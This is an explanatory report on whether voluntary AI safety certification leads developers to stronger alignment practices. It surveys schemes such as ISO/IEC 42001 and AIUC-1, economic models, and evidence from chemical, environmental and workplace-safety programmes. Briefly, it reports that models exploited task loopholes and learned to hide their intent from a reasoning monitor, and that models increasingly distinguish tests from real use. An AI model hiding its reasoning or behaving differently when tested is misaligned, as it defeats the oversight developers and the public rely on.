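# Does voluntary safety certification beyond legal requirements lead AI developers to stronger alignment practices?

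## What is a beyond-compliance safety certificate, and which exist for AI developers?

In voluntary safety certification, a company asks an independent body to check its products or conduct against a published standard, and receives a certificate if it passes. Builders, hospitals and data-hosting firms have long used such schemes, and some people now want one for artificial intelligence. Brinsa (2026), in *Safe, as They See It*, reported that Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called in October 2026 for a certification process that keeps pace with the technology.

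Supporters hope that a credible certificate would reward companies for doing more than the law requires. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), published by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, argues that a voluntary scheme could lead AI companies to compete on trustworthiness if it is rigorous and independent enough. Sceptics expect weak labels, or certificates that only already careful companies get. The disagreement matters most for alignment, which means making an AI model pursue the goals its developer intends and detecting when it does not.

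### The basic terms

The *floor* is the minimum safety practice that the law requires of every developer it covers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is part of the floor for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. xAI (2025), which makes the Grok models, states that its published framework for handling catastrophic risks complies with the act.

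*Beyond-compliance* means voluntarily doing more than the law requires. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, when no statute required such a document. Like xAI's framework, the RSP sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. By 2026, publishing such a policy had become a legal duty in California. Whether a practice goes beyond compliance therefore depends partly on the date and place.

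*Alignment practices* are what a developer does to make its models pursue intended goals, and to detect and correct cases where they do not. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* describes an example in which researchers used one language model to read the reasoning another model wrote out while it worked, and to flag signs that it was exploiting a loophole in its task. The researchers also tried penalising the "bad thoughts" themselves, but most of the misbehaviour continued and the models learned to hide their intent. An inspector with a checklist might well have given credit for that penalty, which suggests why alignment is hard to certify.

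A *certificate* is a statement by a body other than the developer that the developer or its system meets a published standard. In January 2025, the audit firm Schellman issued one to Anthropic for how the company organises its AI risk management. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) adds that the requirements should be objective and that the certifier typically grants a mark or label. Certification differs from licensing in that a company without a voluntary certificate forgoes only the certificate's benefits, while a company without a required licence may not release its product. NTIA recorded the worry that compulsory licences would protect large incumbents from new entrants.

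### The parts of a certification scheme

Every scheme starts from a standard, a written list of requirements, and needs an assessor to check companies against it. Often, the organisation that writes the standard is not the assessor. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for instance, does not inspect companies or award certificates. Private certification bodies do that work, according to CEPA, a think tank. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers, so a buyer can find out whether anyone vouches for a certifier they don't know.

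The assessor gathers evidence. For AI management systems, the certifier LRQA does this in two stages, according to its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*. Auditors first confirm that the required documents exist and are in use, that top management is committed, and what the audit will cover. A fuller audit follows. LRQA and the client agree beforehand on the dates, the length of the visit and the parts of the business LRQA will see, so the audit is not a surprise inspection.

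After reviewing the evidence, the certifier decides whether the company passes, and a company that passes receives a mark. Google's cloud business, for example, holds a certificate for ISO 9001, a general quality management standard. The standard is unrelated to AI safety, but the certificate's form is typical. The certifier, EY CertifyPoint, allows Google to advertise the certificate only within its stated scope. It also warns that the certificate does not guarantee how well the company performs, because auditors look only at samples.

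The last part is surveillance and the power to withdraw the certificate. Google's certificate, reissued by EY CertifyPoint (2026), expires in June 2027, and the certifier commits to further audits until then. LRQA also requires surveillance visits for a company to keep its approval. Without such follow-up, a certificate would record only how things stood on the day of the audit, which is a serious limitation for a company that releases a new model every few months.

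### Pledges, scorecards, audits and certificates

Public discussion of AI safety often confuses four things that differ in who writes the criteria, who judges, and what the judge can see.

| | Who writes the criteria | Who judges | What the judge sees | What results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | The company, alone or with others | The company | Everything it chooses to look at | A promise |
| Scorecard | An outside body | The same body | Mostly public material and its own tests | A grade nobody applied for |
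| Audit | Varies | An outside examiner | Non-public records | A report, often confidential |
| Certificate | A standard-setter | An outside assessor | Non-public records within an agreed scope | A public mark that can lapse |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September 2026, is a pledge in this sense. An example of an audit is the examination of OpenAI's security and privacy controls under SOC 2, an American auditing standard for firms that hold customer data. The latest report covers the year to June 2026 and is available to customers who log in. Safety audits of frontier developers would examine different claims, and one proposal, the AI Assurance Levels, uses a four-step scale to rank how much confidence such an audit can give. An audit can contribute to a certificate, since a certifier has to evaluate before it can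 decide, but an auditor may also report its findings without passing or failing anyone.

A document called a certificate may be only a scorecard. EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Alignment Certificate*, for example, gives Meta's Llama 4 Maverick a B, with 78 points out of 100. The grade combines scores on topics such as human rights and resistance to historical revisionism, and EuroSafeAI describes the underlying data as preliminary. Nothing on the document indicates that Meta applied for it or opened any records. The "alignment" it grades is how well the model's answers agree with certain political and legal norms, not what Meta does to align its models.

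### ISO/IEC 42001

The AI certificate most widely held among large developers certifies compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, which means it covers how an organisation runs itself. According to CEPA, a company that follows it must assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess the risks, document its decisions, monitor how the systems perform and act when something goes wrong. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, governs the certifiers. The British Standards Institution (BSI) presents it as a way to ensure that auditors have consistent skills and enough rigour.

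Several frontier developers hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but for different parts of their business. Google Cloud announced its certificate in December 2024 (Manfra, 2024). Its *ISO/IEC 42001* page lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app as the scope, and does not mention Google DeepMind, the division that trains the Gemini models. Anthropic (2025) followed in January 2025 with a certificate from Schellman, a certifier accredited by the American body ANAB. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) records the certificate but does not state its scope, while Anthropic lists it in a help article on its commercial products. Microsoft obtained a certificate for Security Copilot and for Azure AI Foundry Models, its service for renting access to models.

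OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes its certification most broadly. It says the company's management system under ISO/IEC 42001 covers its consumer and business products and its models, and it displays a badge reading "ISO 42001 Certified". It does not name the assessor, and the table of audited products in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) has no column for the standard. Meta and xAI appear to hold no such certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) shows only a yes-or-no security questionnaire for Grok.

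The standard deals with alignment only indirectly. Anthropic says its certified system includes "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended", which is close to a description of alignment work. But according to Google Cloud, the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". A developer could write down the risk that a model deceives its overseers, put someone in charge of that risk, choose a test, and review the results every year, and an auditor would count all of that in its favour. The standard leaves the developer to decide whether the test was any good and whether the result should have stopped a release, so two companies with very different alignment practices could both pass.

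ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore voluntary but not especially demanding. A beyond-compliance certificate in the full sense must require more than the law does and let outsiders see who has done more. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares ten AI governance instruments and rates ISO/IEC 42001 strong on assurance and credibility, but "None" on real-world impact and on giving the market a usable signal. The paper treats the standard as a baseline from which a better scheme could start.

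### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 deals more directly with the behaviour of AI systems. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. Schellman credits its founding to "experts from Anthropic". The standard has more than fifty requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

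Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the certification procedure, which usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps between the vendor's practice and the standard and helps the vendor close them. It then tests the agent, such as by trying to make it leak data, produce harmful output or use a tool unsafely. An outside auditor examines the evidence and judges whether the agent conforms to the standard. Schellman was the first firm to take that role, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of operational controls under the same scheme. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between the annual audits, a more frequent follow-up than most certificates involve.

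The obvious worry is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available, as Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The vendor picks the auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business would bear the losses if a certified agent failed, so leniency would cost them money. That is a fair answer for harms that lead to insurance claims, but a much weaker one for a fault that stays hidden or a catastrophe larger than any policy would pay for.

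Bramwell (2026) reported in October, in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, that the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body that governs SOC 2, had joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for the business risks of AI systems and agents.

Some of AIUC's tests concern alignment. They check, for example, whether an agent makes unauthorised tool calls, which are actions its operator did not intend. Moras, in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification*, contrasts this with security certificates, from which a buyer learns a good deal about how a vendor protects data and less about how its agent behaves. But the tests cover only the finished product, not how the underlying model was trained or what its developer did after finding a problem. The requirements on the most serious risks are also loose. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* describes one as a requirement to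 "implement or document guardrails" against catastrophic misuse. Because paperwork alone can satisfy it, Zeltser advises buyers to check what testing took place in this area.

Most of the companies that announce the certificate sell applications. Cursor makes a coding tool and BlackLine makes software for finance departments, and neither is a frontier developer. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported BlackLine's certificate in November.

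### The Digital Trust Council's proposal

*Closing the AI Trust Gap*, which the Digital Trust Council published in July 2026, comes closest to a design for a beyond-compliance certificate. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that legal minimums risk becoming the most that companies do, because companies aim for the minimum and nobody can tell when one of them exceeds it. They propose a three-layer system in which regulation sets the minimum, technical standards spell it out, and tiered certificates verify performance against those standards.

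The lowest tier would use evidence that many companies already produce, such as pre-release evaluations, monitoring logs and incident records. Each higher tier would require stronger proof of good outcomes once a system is in use. The assessor would have to be a third party with no conflict of interest with the AI industry, but the paper does not name one.

Alignment plays a small part here too. The paper lists "how models are trained and aligned" among the things an assessor should examine, but sets no criteria for judging it. It focuses mainly on whether a system benefits the people it affects. A medical assistant that demonstrably improved access to care might do very well under such a scheme even if the developer of its underlying model had done little to check that model for deception. The paper also acknowledges that a certificate will not change behaviour if buyers ignore it, so it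 calls for its use in procurement rules and by insurers and investors. The scheme is still a design, and no company holds its certificate.

### The missing certificate, and what stands in for it

No frontier developer appears to hold a certificate for alignment practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic and OpenAI both list ISO/IEC 42001 among their credentials. Anthropic's other credentials cover information security and health data, while OpenAI's cover security, privacy and payments.

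The main obstacle is the lack of an agreed standard. The Schwartz Reisman Institute observed in 2024 that AI standards described how organisations should make decisions but not what those decisions should achieve, and argued that governments would have to supply those objectives. Brinsa adds that a certificate can describe what a model did under a specified test, but the same model poses different risks when it can send an email than when it can only draft one for review. On this view, a certificate should cover a particular combination of model, permissions and safeguards, and assessors should review it when any of these changes.

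Without a certificate, anyone who wants to know which developers do more than the law requires has to rely on pledges, safety frameworks and scorecards. A safety framework resembles a standard, and a detailed one can be more specific about alignment than ISO/IEC 42001. But the company that writes it also decides whether it has complied and can change the text, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its RSP in February 2026. Anthropic could not have rewritten ISO/IEC 42001 and could only have given up its certificate publicly. A pledge made jointly with rivals or a government is harder to change quietly, but it is usually less specific about what counts as keeping it.

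Scorecards such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index use independent graders and criteria that the companies cannot alter, but the graders see mainly what the companies disclose. A developer with careful but unpublished practices may therefore score worse than a less careful one that publishes more.

These differences limit what we can learn about certification from the substitutes. A company dropping a pledge is evidence about promises made without an outside assessor. If an assessor could have withdrawn a mark, the company might have kept its pledge, or it might have given up the mark.

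## When does a certificate make it worth doing more than the law requires?

A company will keep a voluntary certificate only as long as it benefits from doing so. Economists have explained the benefit in three ways. Buyers may pay more when someone vouches for quality they cannot see. A certificate may set careful companies apart because careless ones find it too expensive to earn. Or the members of a scheme may share a good reputation that outsiders cannot use. Each explanation also suggests a way the scheme could fail.

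### Hidden quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how a market can collapse when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Suppose used cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5 and a buyer would pay at most 0.75. If the price drops to 0.75, owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them and the average quality falls again. The same problem arises at every price, so no cars are sold.

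More generally, Akerlof argued that when buyers judge by the average, the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group. A developer that spends months testing its model for deception slightly improves what buyers think of AI models in general, and its rivals get most of the benefit. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, licences and diplomas among the institutions that counteract this problem, and a safety certificate serves the same purpose.

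Akerlof's picture fits AI fairly well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. A customer with a trial account is even less likely to find them. One important difference is that Akerlof's car owner knows whether the car is a lemon, whereas a developer knows what it spent on alignment and what its tests found, but perhaps not whether the model is aligned. Buyers could learn about the spending and the tests from a certificate, but not about a fault that the developer itself has missed.

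One could test the argument by asking buyers to bid for two equally capable models before and after learning how carefully each developer had tested its model. If the bids did not change, better information would not be enough to reward safety.

### Costly signals

A certificate helps buyers only if careless companies do not hold it too. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when only the better candidates will get a certificate, using education as the example. In his model, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and employers cannot tell them apart. A unit of schooling costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Schooling does not change what anyone produces.

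Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by going to school, so he accepts the wage of 1 instead. A more productive worker would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so he goes to school. The employers are therefore right to believe that educated workers produce more. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has the same result. Below 1, everybody gets the schooling, so it distinguishes no one, and above 2, nobody does.

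A certificate works as a signal only if earning it costs careful developers less than careless ones, which Spence called a critical assumption. This is plausible for an alignment certificate that requires work a careful developer does anyway, such as monitoring its own AI agents and keeping records of failed tests, but much less plausible for one that requires paperwork. A careless company can hire people to write policies as cheaply as a careful one can, and a large careless company may find this easier than a small careful one. ISO/IEC 42001, which leaves each developer to choose its own tests, has this weakness.

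Spence's example should worry supporters of certification for two reasons. First, the schooling only sorts workers who already differed, without making anyone more productive. A certificate could likewise identify the careful developers without making any developer more careful. Second, signalling can leave everyone worse off. If half the workers belong to each group, employers with no signal would pay everyone the average of 1.5, which is more than the 1 or 1.25 that workers end up with when schooling is the signal. A certificate that consisted mostly of expensive procedures that don't improve safety would have the same effect.

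Researchers need records of what developers did before they applied to tell whether certification improved their practices or attracted developers who were already careful. If certified developers were just as careful a year earlier, the certificate did not change their practices.

### A shared reputation

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, treat ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, as a club. Members take on costs that the law does not impose, and in return they share a brand name that only members can use. In a successful club, this reward leads members to do more for the environment than they would have done alone. *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006) adds that firms weigh the benefits and costs as they perceive them, so the same club can attract one firm and not another.

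The shared name also gives each member a reason to shirk. A member that displays the logo but skips the work saves all the money the work would have required, while any damage from public exposure is spread across the club. In a club of ten similar companies, the shirker might bear a tenth of that damage. Honest members can see this, so they have less reason to keep up their own efforts. A club therefore needs inspections and a believable threat of expulsion, both of which are harder to sustain if certifiers compete for clients.

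In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash describe a tension in all such programmes between attracting members and upholding standards. A club does little good if it is so strict that few firms join or so lax that they all do. *Green Clubs* (2010), a formal model, adds that the reputational reward shrinks as more firms share it. In this model, if monitoring is perfect but the government cannot control the club's size, the government may prefer an industry sponsor when the public benefit is small and an environmental group when it is large. The public benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe would be very large, which counts against a label run by the AI industry.

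The club argument predicts that a scandal at one certified developer would drive more customers away from the other certified developers than from uncertified ones. Nobody can check this until several frontier developers hold the same demanding certificate.

### The developer's condition

The three arguments feed into one calculation. A developer gains by adopting the stronger practices and certifying them if

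**label revenue + saved liability > cost of the practices + cost of delay.**

*Label revenue* is the extra income the certificate brings the developer. *Saved liability* is the expected reduction in damages, fines and insurance premiums. The *cost of the practices* includes staff, computing power and the audit itself. The *cost of delay* is what the developer loses by releasing its models later. All four terms include only changes that result from seeking the certificate, so a developer that already does everything the standard requires pays for little more than the audit, and its certificate brings no new safety work.

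The numbers below are invented for illustration. They could stand for millions of dollars per model release.

| Situation | Label revenue | Saved liability | Cost of practices | Cost of delay | Net gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer certifies alone | 20 | 10 | 15 | 25 | −10 | Decline |
| Its main rivals certify too | 20 | 10 | 15 | 5 | +10 | Certify |
| Everyone holds the label | 5 | 10 | 15 | 5 | −5 | Drop out |
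| Everyone holds it and liability matters more | 5 | 20 | 15 | 5 | +5 | Stay |

Certification delays releases, so a developer that certifies alone loses customers to faster rivals. If its main rivals accept the same delay, it loses far fewer, and certification is profitable. Each developer may therefore be willing to certify if the others do, but none will go first. A joint announcement could break this deadlock, as could a large customer that required certification from all of them at once.

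Once every developer holds the certificate, it no longer sets any of them apart, and a developer does better to leave the scheme. When one leaves, staying becomes harder for the rest because they again face a competitor that can release sooner.

Label revenue may not fall from 20 to 5. Spence's argument suggests that when every good company has a certificate, buyers will take its absence as a bad sign. Label revenue is the difference between what a developer earns with the label and without it, so it could stay high if buyers penalize uncertified companies heavily enough. With the other numbers unchanged, the developer stays certified as long as label revenue is above 10.

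Governments partly control how much liability a certificate saves, since they can promise certified companies lighter treatment. But Coglianese and Nash found that the American government's environmental programmes with the most significant regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members, which they attribute to how agencies designed the programmes. Generous rewards may come with entry conditions that deter most firms.

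Applying the condition to a real developer would require knowing what contracts it won because of the label, what insurers quoted it with and without the label, how much it added to its safety budget, and how much income it lost while a finished model waited for checks. Much of this information is private.

### Harm to people outside the market

The condition does not include harm to third parties. Suppose the stronger practices would prevent an expected 100 of harm to people who are neither customers nor shareholders of the developer. If the developer certified alone, society would see a net gain of 90, but the developer would still decline because it would lose 10.

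Avoiding liability gives a developer a financial reason to prevent some of this harm, but only as much as a court or regulator can make it pay for. A bankrupt company cannot compensate the victims of a catastrophe, and victims may not be able to prove which model was responsible.

Buyers may pay extra for a labeled product's reliability, but not for protection against catastrophe. A firm that buys a coding agent benefits directly if the agent does not delete its files, and may well pay more for that. If the developer also lowers the chance of a global disaster, the firm shares this benefit with everyone else, including competitors who bought a cheaper product. Some alignment work both improves reliability and reduces catastrophic risk. But testing whether a model would deceive its own developers may bring the buyer little, so a label that depended on buyers' money would tend to leave it out.

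### Safety investment along the supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms. A travel agency might use the model as a chatbot and be harmed when it gives customers bad legal advice. The provider decides how much to spend on safety and then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms add safety training of their own and decide how much to sell. Accidents become rarer as safety data accumulate, and in the basic version only the firms bear the losses from them.

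Competition leads these firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, which benefits the firm but not the industry. In Tsoy's formulas, a given cost reduction is worth twice as much to one firm as to the industry when there are four firms whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical. But adding competitors does not always improve safety, because it also lowers profits, and each firm's safety target falls as the number of firms grows.

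The provider has weaker incentives to invest in safety because it keeps only part of the gain, and bargaining leaves the rest with the firms. It may therefore spend too little on safety, even by the industry's own standard. Frontier developers are the providers in today's market. Companies like Cursor and BlackLine, which hold the AIUC-1 certificate, are closer to the travel agency, and the encouraging part of Tsoy's result applies mainly to them.

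The model also gives reason to doubt that greater liability will sustain a certificate. If the law moves existing liability from the firms to the provider, only the fee changes, because the provider passes the cost on. New liability raises safety spending when training can prevent most accidents. Otherwise it can reduce safety spending by shrinking everyone's profits. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk, and the model has no release dates, so it leaves out losses from delay. To test the main results, researchers would need to compare firms' safety spending in markets with few and many competitors, and check whether providers of safer models can charge more.

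Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* how a rule that covers only downstream firms could do harm. In their model, a general-purpose developer brings a system to some level of safety, and a downstream specialist then raises it further. Revenue grows with the final level of safety, and the two companies agree on how to split that revenue before either invests. Each company's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds.

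Suppose all the coefficients equal 1 and the companies share revenue equally. With no rule, each adds 0.25, final safety is 0.50 and each earns about 0.19. Now suppose the law requires only the specialist to ensure that final safety reaches 0.40. The developer can invest nothing, because the specialist must still meet the requirement. Final safety falls to 0.40, the developer's profit rises to 0.20 and the specialist's drops to 0.04. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, some weak floor backfires in this way whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue.

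Floors on both companies can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.50 and the specialist 1.00, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. Both prefer this outcome, but without a rule they could not rely on each other to deliver it, because the specialist moves last and would profit by doing less than it had promised. The floors hold both companies to their commitments. A voluntary certificate might do the same if both companies joined before investing and leaving was expensive. However, Laufer and colleagues assume strict penalties, whereas a company can usually give up a certificate.

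Tsoy does not reproduce the backfiring effect, and attributes its absence to the model's simple cost curve and lack of an explicit account of downstream competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain probably matters too. In Tsoy's model, the parties set the fee after the provider has invested, so a provider that neglects safety receives less. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the shares are already fixed, so the developer can leave the safety work to the specialist without losing its share. Real contracts would show which assumption is more realistic. The most direct test would compare a developer's safety spending before and after a new standard began to apply to its customers but not to the developer.

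### Promises in a race

Neither supply-chain model includes a race between frontier developers. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model such a race in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Two developers compete over many rounds for a large prize. Working safely costs money and is slower, but a developer that skips safety work risks a disaster that wipes out its gains.

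When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the outcome depends on how likely disaster is for a developer that always cuts corners. Below about 33%, developers as a group do better by taking the risk. Above about 78%, they tend to choose safety without outside pressure. Between those two levels, they would do better if all were careful, but they still tend to cut corners.

Han and colleagues then let developers promise to work safely. A promise binds only if the rival makes it too, and only developers that break a promise are punished, by being slowed down. Some developers keep their promise and punish those that break theirs, some keep it but leave punishment to others, and some break it. Developers that make no promise either cut corners or work safely anyway. The more successful strategies spread as developers imitate them.

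When risk is low, developers who openly cut corners dominate. Han and colleagues count this as an advantage over punishing all unsafe work, which would suppress worthwhile innovation. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the dominant developers are those who punish cheats, meaning developers who break a promise to work safely. At higher risks, developers who work safely without promising to do so dominate. Cheats can survive when punishing them slows the punisher as much as the cheat. The results are similar when the punishment comes from an outside institution, which is the closest case to a certifier.

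This is the best theoretical case for a voluntary scheme, but its assumptions fit alignment poorly. In the model, a disaster destroys only the winnings of the developer that took the risk, so "low risk" means low risk to that developer. Nobody would accept a 30% chance of a disaster that also struck the public. The model also assumes that partners can see when a developer has broken its promise, whereas a real developer could neglect alignment work for a long time without outsiders noticing. Even the developers in the model that keep their promises cut corners whenever a rival refuses to make one. To judge whether the result applies to alignment, we would need to know how often breaches are discovered and how much a developer loses when a certifier withdraws its mark.

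Experiments can at least test whether people behave as such models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a similar game online in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The leader at the end won a prize, but a winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything, with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

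The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict the choice. Later exploratory analysis instead linked unsafe choices to the opponent's behavior. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, although this finding was less robust. These associations do not prove that one player's choice caused the other's.

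The experiment suggests that, in judging whether a certificate is worthwhile for a developer, what the developer loses through delay deserves more attention than the liability it saves. A much larger personal penalty made no clear difference, while a rival's behaviour apparently did. But the players were risking small online earnings, and none could sign a commitment or lose a certificate. Fernández Domingos and Han leave commitment, monitoring and liability to future work. A follow-up experiment could offer a certificate to randomly chosen pairs and vary how often an inspector caught cheating.

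## What did such programmes achieve in other industries?

Chemical companies, factories and car makers have had voluntary schemes for decades, so researchers have been able to study the results. Chemical firms that joined a code without outside inspection improved no faster than firms that stayed out. Audited environmental certificates seem to have improved factories' performance somewhat. Car makers redesigned dozens of models to pass a new crash test, but strengthened some of them only on the side that the testers hit.

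### The selection problem

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, which makes its effect hard to measure. Suppose ten factories make the same product. Five emit 50 tonnes of pollution a year and five emit 100. If the cleaner five join a programme and none of the ten changes its emissions, members will emit half as much as non-members although the programme has achieved nothing. Resources' *Eco-Certification in Developing Countries* concludes that schemes that mainly attract already-green producers will do little for the environment.

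Selection can also make a useful programme look bad. If the five dirtier firms join to improve their image and cut their emissions from 100 to 80, they will still emit more than non-members, which emit 50.

A simple remedy is to compare changes in pollution instead of levels. In the first example neither group changes, so this comparison correctly finds no effect. But a factory may join just when it was about to improve anyway, perhaps because a new manager cares about pollution. Researchers therefore also try to adjust for the decision to join, for example by finding an "instrument", something that makes a factory more likely to join but affects its pollution in no other way. Differences in membership that come from the instrument are then almost as good as random, but convincing instruments are rare.

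STAP is the scientific advisory panel of a fund that pays for environmental projects in poorer countries. Its *Environmental Certification and the GEF* (2020) warns that self-selection has limited the impact of a wide range of voluntary programmes, and that project designers typically don't account for it.

### A code without inspectors

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in October 1989, when its reputation was declining. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, required every member to adopt the programme.

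According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the codes that members had to follow listed more than 100 management practices but set no level of pollution. A company could meet the requirement for ongoing waste reduction by using less office paper. Each year it graded its own progress and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to check. The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

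King and Lenox tested whether members reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. They collected emissions reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, and weighted the chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and treated it as dirty for its kind if it emitted more than predicted.

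Dirtier firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, so selection here made the programme look worse. Between 1990 and 1996, members also improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors, by about a tenth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes. King and Lenox then compared each firm's performance inside and outside the programme, which removes any lasting difference between firms. The gap was no longer statistically significant, largely because this method estimates the effect only from firms that joined or left, and membership grew only from 130 to 160 firms. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care brought its members no visible improvement and weak evidence that it did harm.

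Over the same decade, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Non-members cut emissions faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members and so looked dirtier than they were. The study covers only toxic releases, so members could have improved in other areas, such as preventing accidents.

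The industry did change the programme. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of Responsible Care replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal government report credited the research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

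### Awards for good performers

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started Performance Track in 2000 to recognise facilities that went beyond the law. According to *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management* in Issues in Science and Technology, the theory was that weak firms would copy strong ones to win the same rewards. Each member needed an environmental management system and a record of obeying the law. It also had to keep in contact with its local community and promise two to four further improvements over three years. In return, it received public recognition and became a low priority for routine federal inspections. The programme had 417 members by January 2007.

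In 2007 the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, published a check on 40 randomly chosen members in *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value*. Thirty of them had completed a three-year cycle, and only two of those thirty had met all the goals they had committed to. That result overstates the members' failure, because EPA staff had encouraged them to set goals they might miss, and the 40 facilities had improved on their starting points by an average of 16%. However, members supplied these figures themselves and the programme did not validate them.

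The watchdog also compared members with the average for their industries, using enforcement and emissions records. Of 35 members that officials had inspected, 22 did better than their industry's average on every measure of compliance and 13 did worse on at least one. Of 27 that reported toxic releases, 22 released less than the average and five released more. The EPA had expelled 20 members for not sending in reports and 25 for inadequate management systems, but as of August 2006 it had never asked a facility to leave for breaking the law.

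Comparing members with an industry average cannot show whether joining improved facilities or whether better facilities were more likely to join. The EPA Office of Inspector General summarises a 2006 study by Coglianese and Nash that addressed this question. The EPA had admitted applicants with better environmental records than those it rejected. But the study did not find that members outperformed comparable facilities that had never applied, and the prospect of membership did not necessarily lead facilities to improve. Members differed in that they valued recognition and were "joiners". The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* later reported on a further study that cast doubt on the programme's value. A safety award for AI developers could easily produce the same pattern if it appealed mainly to companies that already advertise their caution.

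Since 1982 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run the Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognise worksites with exemplary safety systems and exempt them from routine inspections. OSHA officials defended the scheme by pointing out that members' injury rates were about half their industries' averages. But OSHA admits only sites with low injury rates, so selection alone could explain the difference.

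The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the scheme in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009). It drew a random sample of 184 sites and, where the data allowed, compared each site's reported injury rate with the rate OSHA noted on its visit. The two differed in 35% of cases. One site had reported zero when the real figure was 1.7. Some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's injury limits to press workers not to report injuries. Rewarding low reported injury rates gives sites a reason to under-report, and a certificate that counted an AI developer's self-reported incidents would create the same incentive.

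GAO also looked at all 30 member sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008, with 32 deaths in total. OSHA let 17 of the sites stay in the programme until their next scheduled review. One of them kept its place in the top tier after inspectors cited it for ten violations related to a death, seven of them serious. Meanwhile, OSHA's national office was giving its regions yearly targets for new members, and the number of sites grew from 1,039 in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008.

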